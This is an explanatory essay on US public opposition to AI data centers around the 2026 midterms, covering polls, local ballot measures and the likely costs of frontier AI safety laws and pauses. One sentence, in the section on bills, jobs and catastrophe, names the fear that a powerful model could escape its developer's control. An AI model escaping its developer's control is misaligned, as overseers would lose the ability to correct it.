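The reasons people give depend on how a survey asks for them. In an article on the news site TPM (2026), survey researchers describe asking 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13 per cent a general distrust of AI and its makers, and only 10 per cent utility costs. In the Navigator survey, higher energy use and utility bills were the most common concern, at 44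 per cent, followed by water at 38 per cent. Many people seem to worry about their bills even if bills are not the first thing they mention. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents said they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut next.

A data center can raise its neighbours' bills because it needs new power plants and lines, and the utility may spread part of the cost across all its customers. Suppose the extra equipment costs $300 million a year and the data center pays $200 million of it. If two million households share the rest, each pays:

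$100 million ÷ 2 million = $50 a year

Distrust of AI itself also feeds the opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having a data center nearby, while those who think AI will help society are more open to one. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan in which people called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When Buchanan explained that data centers help run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

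### The local votes of November 2026

Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November, and opponents of development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Other trackers counted 45 measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of them, and that 77 per cent of all votes went against development.

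The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, where a statewide coalition had helped residents draft them. Opposition is probably weaker nationally than the votes suggest, but national polls also find majorities against local data centers.

Many of the measures were also milder than a ban. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that some last only 180 days and that the most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That cap allows a modest data center but excludes the largest AI sites, which use hundreds of megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and their owners may profit because they will face fewer new competitors.

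The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of under 1,000 people. Its measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the council approved another large project, and voters rejected it 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor denied that the result was simply a verdict on data centers. A $3 billion site was already under construction, and a councilman told The Straits Times that if the measure passed, the developer might take the site, and its tax revenue, out of the town's boundaries. A yes vote therefore put local revenue at risk, and Minnesota townships have a similar stake in the wind turbines they tax.

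### Politicians who changed position

Several politicians who had welcomed data centers changed their position before the election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early advocate, introduced a bill to make operators cover the extra electricity and water costs they cause. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze several projects until they passed an audit, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes all three moves and reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers.

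Husted and Abbott lost despite the change. Sherrod Brown beat Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium. But Republicans lost heavily across the country, so these two defeats are weak evidence about the effect of data centers. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because their opponents had by then turned against data centers too.

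The researchers in TPM found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean that the issue won votes for Democrats. It could also mean that people who had turned against Trump turned against data centers because he kept praising them, which would be the kind of party cue that Coggins and her colleagues describe.

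### How 56 per cent and 1 per cent can both be right

In the exit poll NBC reported, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that 1 per cent named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reported a similarly low figure before the election.

| Poll | What respondents did | AI or data centers | Cost of living |
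|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Rated each issue as a factor in their vote | 56% | 89% |
| Navigator, September | Named priorities for the president and Congress | 16% | 60% |
| NBC, October | Named the most important issue | 3% | Most common answer |
| Echelon Insights, June | Named the biggest issue | 1% | 29% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Named what drove their vote | 1% | Not reported |

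The exit poll let people call every issue important. If 56 of 100 voters consider AI a major factor, but 55 of those 56 care more about prices, corruption or the war in Iran, only one of the 100 will name AI when a pollster asks for a single answer. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) shows that AI came last of the five issues in the exit poll, behind corruption (90 per cent), the cost of living, the war (74) and immigration enforcement (73).

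Adding "crucial" and "major" also makes the totals large. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) describes a separate poll in which only a little over half of voters called corruption "crucial", slightly more than said so of the cost of living.

The low figures in the single-answer polls understate how much data centers mattered. Reason argues that someone who is angry about a data center because of the electricity bill will probably name the cost of living, so these polls count some of the anger about data centers as concern about the cost of living. The 56 per cent figure, by contrast, overstates how many people voted mainly on AI.

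The Navigator surveys are the best evidence of a trend, because the group asked about policy priorities in both December 2025 and September 2026. The share naming AI rose quickly, from 7 to 16 per cent, but remained far below the shares for jobs (44 per cent) and health care (38 per cent). Navigator also polled 3,000 midterm voters after the election. The summary by Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, puts the cost of living first and lists health care, corruption, immigration and the war as other influences, without mentioning AI. But Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports from the same poll that voters preferred the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin. Most Americans favour stricter policy on AI, and AI is a growing concern for them, but few put it first.

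Comparable rankings from other countries are scarce. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, one of the highest shares. The median across the countries was 34 per cent. The survey did not measure how AI ranks against other issues, so it cannot show whether European voters would reward or punish a government for acting on it. Data centers have also caused local anger outside the United States. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a data center planned by Meta came first in the council election of March 2022, and Meta later gave up the project.

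### Bills, jobs and catastrophe

People angry about AI may be worried about their electricity bill, their job or a disaster, and a law that addresses one of these worries may do nothing about the others.

Household energy bills are the easiest concern to address. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from costs caused by data centers. A House bill would make data centers pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both.

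Worry about work is harder to answer. In early 2026, 38 per cent of Americans expected AI to harm the national economy over the next ten years and 19 per cent expected it to help, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns that year, says in Mills's article that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just begun. He admits that politicians do not yet have robust answers.

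Frontier safety laws deal with the third worry, that a powerful model could help someone attack a city's water supply or escape its developer's control. It is unclear how many voters have this in mind. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three quarters of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI. Some of them were probably thinking of biological weapons, but others may have meant children's chatbots or layoffs. A government can take this result as permission to pass a frontier law, but it should not expect the law to calm people who are complaining about their electricity bills, because the law would not change those bills.

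### Who pays for frontier rules

The existing laws apply to very few companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take about three million years at a trillion operations a second. The law's main duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
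| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California's | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Assess safety continually; report incidents; undergo independent audits |

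Illinois's bill, SB 315, borrows from California's law. None of the three measures in the table charges users, so people would pay only if a developer passed on its compliance costs.

That cost could be small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer employs 100 extra people at $300,000 each and spends another $20 million a year on audits and testing. It has 500 million users, 25 million of them paying subscribers.

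100 × $300,000 + $20 million = $50 million a year

$50 million ÷ 500 million users = $0.10 per user a year

$50 million ÷ 25 million subscribers = $2 per subscriber a year

The French fuel-tax increase planned for January 2019 would have cost a rural diesel driver about €84.50 a year, and the full series of planned increases would have cost about €300 a year by 2022. Even if the developer's costs were ten times higher, each subscriber would pay $20. Subscribers would not see the charge on a receipt, whereas French drivers saw the tax every time they filled up.

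The burden could be heavier for a company just above the revenue threshold. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same compliance costs would equal 10 per cent of revenue. Such a company has good reason to lobby for a higher threshold, but its customers can usually switch to a rival. The public would be much more likely to notice an emergency order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act, because everyone who relied on the model would lose access at once.

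### The industry's $600 billion estimate

The trade group CCIA claims a much larger cost. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions that state laws slow adoption and that adoption makes the economy grow.

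A rough calculation shows how strong these assumptions are. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of American national income, so $561 billion in revenue requires roughly this much additional income:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 = $3,300 billion

Spread over ten years, that is $330 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of the US economy. State AI laws would have to hold back the whole economy by that much on average. This is conceivable if many states adopted strict and conflicting rules on hiring, lending and medicine, but hardly plausible for laws that make a handful of developers publish safety plans. If state laws slowed adoption by half as much as Wagener assumes, the total would drop to about $320 billion.

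Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity and is not an independent estimate. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is not an estimate of what frontier safety rules cost. A full comparison would subtract any harm the state laws prevent and the cost of any federal rules that replaced them.

### Measures that people would notice

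A government might require AI companies to check the identity of everyone who uses their strongest models, to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. Britain's experience with age checks suggests how people might react. When websites had to start checking users' ages under the Online Safety Act in July 2025, many people downloaded software to get around the checks, and more than 500,000 signed a petition to repeal the law. The government kept it. Identity checks for a few specialised tools, such as those that search for security flaws, would affect far fewer people.

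Rules could also lead companies to withhold or remove features. Users can become strongly attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying users within days. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after a data-protection order. No mass protest followed, but the product was then only a few months old. Boudreau reports that 55 per cent of Americans now use AI tools at least once a week, so a similar interruption would affect many more people and much more of their work.

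A large price increase would start to resemble a fuel tax. If stricter testing or liability rules raised the price of a subscription from $20 to $25 a month, the user would pay $60 more a year, about what the fuel tax increase planned for January 2019 would have cost an average French household with a diesel car. But the user could cancel or choose a cheaper service, while many French drivers had no other way to get to work.

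Limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would mostly affect programmers, university researchers and small companies. They are too few to swing an election, but they would understand the loss immediately and already talk to one another online. Large firms that release open models would pay for lobbyists. The affected groups therefore meet Patashnik's conditions for counter-mobilization better than ordinary chatbot users do. A ban would also be hard to enforce for models people have already copied onto their own machines.

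A long pause in development would have the widest effects. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. Users could presumably keep the models they have, so few would feel an immediate loss. They would miss out on future improvements, possibly including medical ones. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research, but patients could not know which treatments a pause had delayed, just as they cannot when drug approval is slow.

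People with savings could see their losses much sooner. Suppose a worker has $50,000 in a retirement fund, 30 per cent of it in companies that depend on AI, and a pause cuts the value of those companies by a fifth:

$50,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 = $3,000

That is ten times the yearly cost the French rural driver faced by 2022, though it is a one-time paper loss and the shares might recover. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) links a fall of more than 5 per cent in the Nasdaq, two days after the midterms, to fears of data center moratoriums. One market fall is weak evidence, especially as investors were also reacting to a change in control of Congress and a report that Microsoft was ending a large deal for AI computing. Still, it suggests that people's savings might lose value before a moratorium had stopped any work.

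A pause that also halted construction would please many people who live near planned data centers, and it might hold down their electricity bills. But building workers would lose their jobs on those sites. TechRadar reports that labour unions have generally been more favourable to data centers than the public has, because the projects offer steady work and good wages. Those workers would know what they had lost, and their unions could organise them against the pause from the start.
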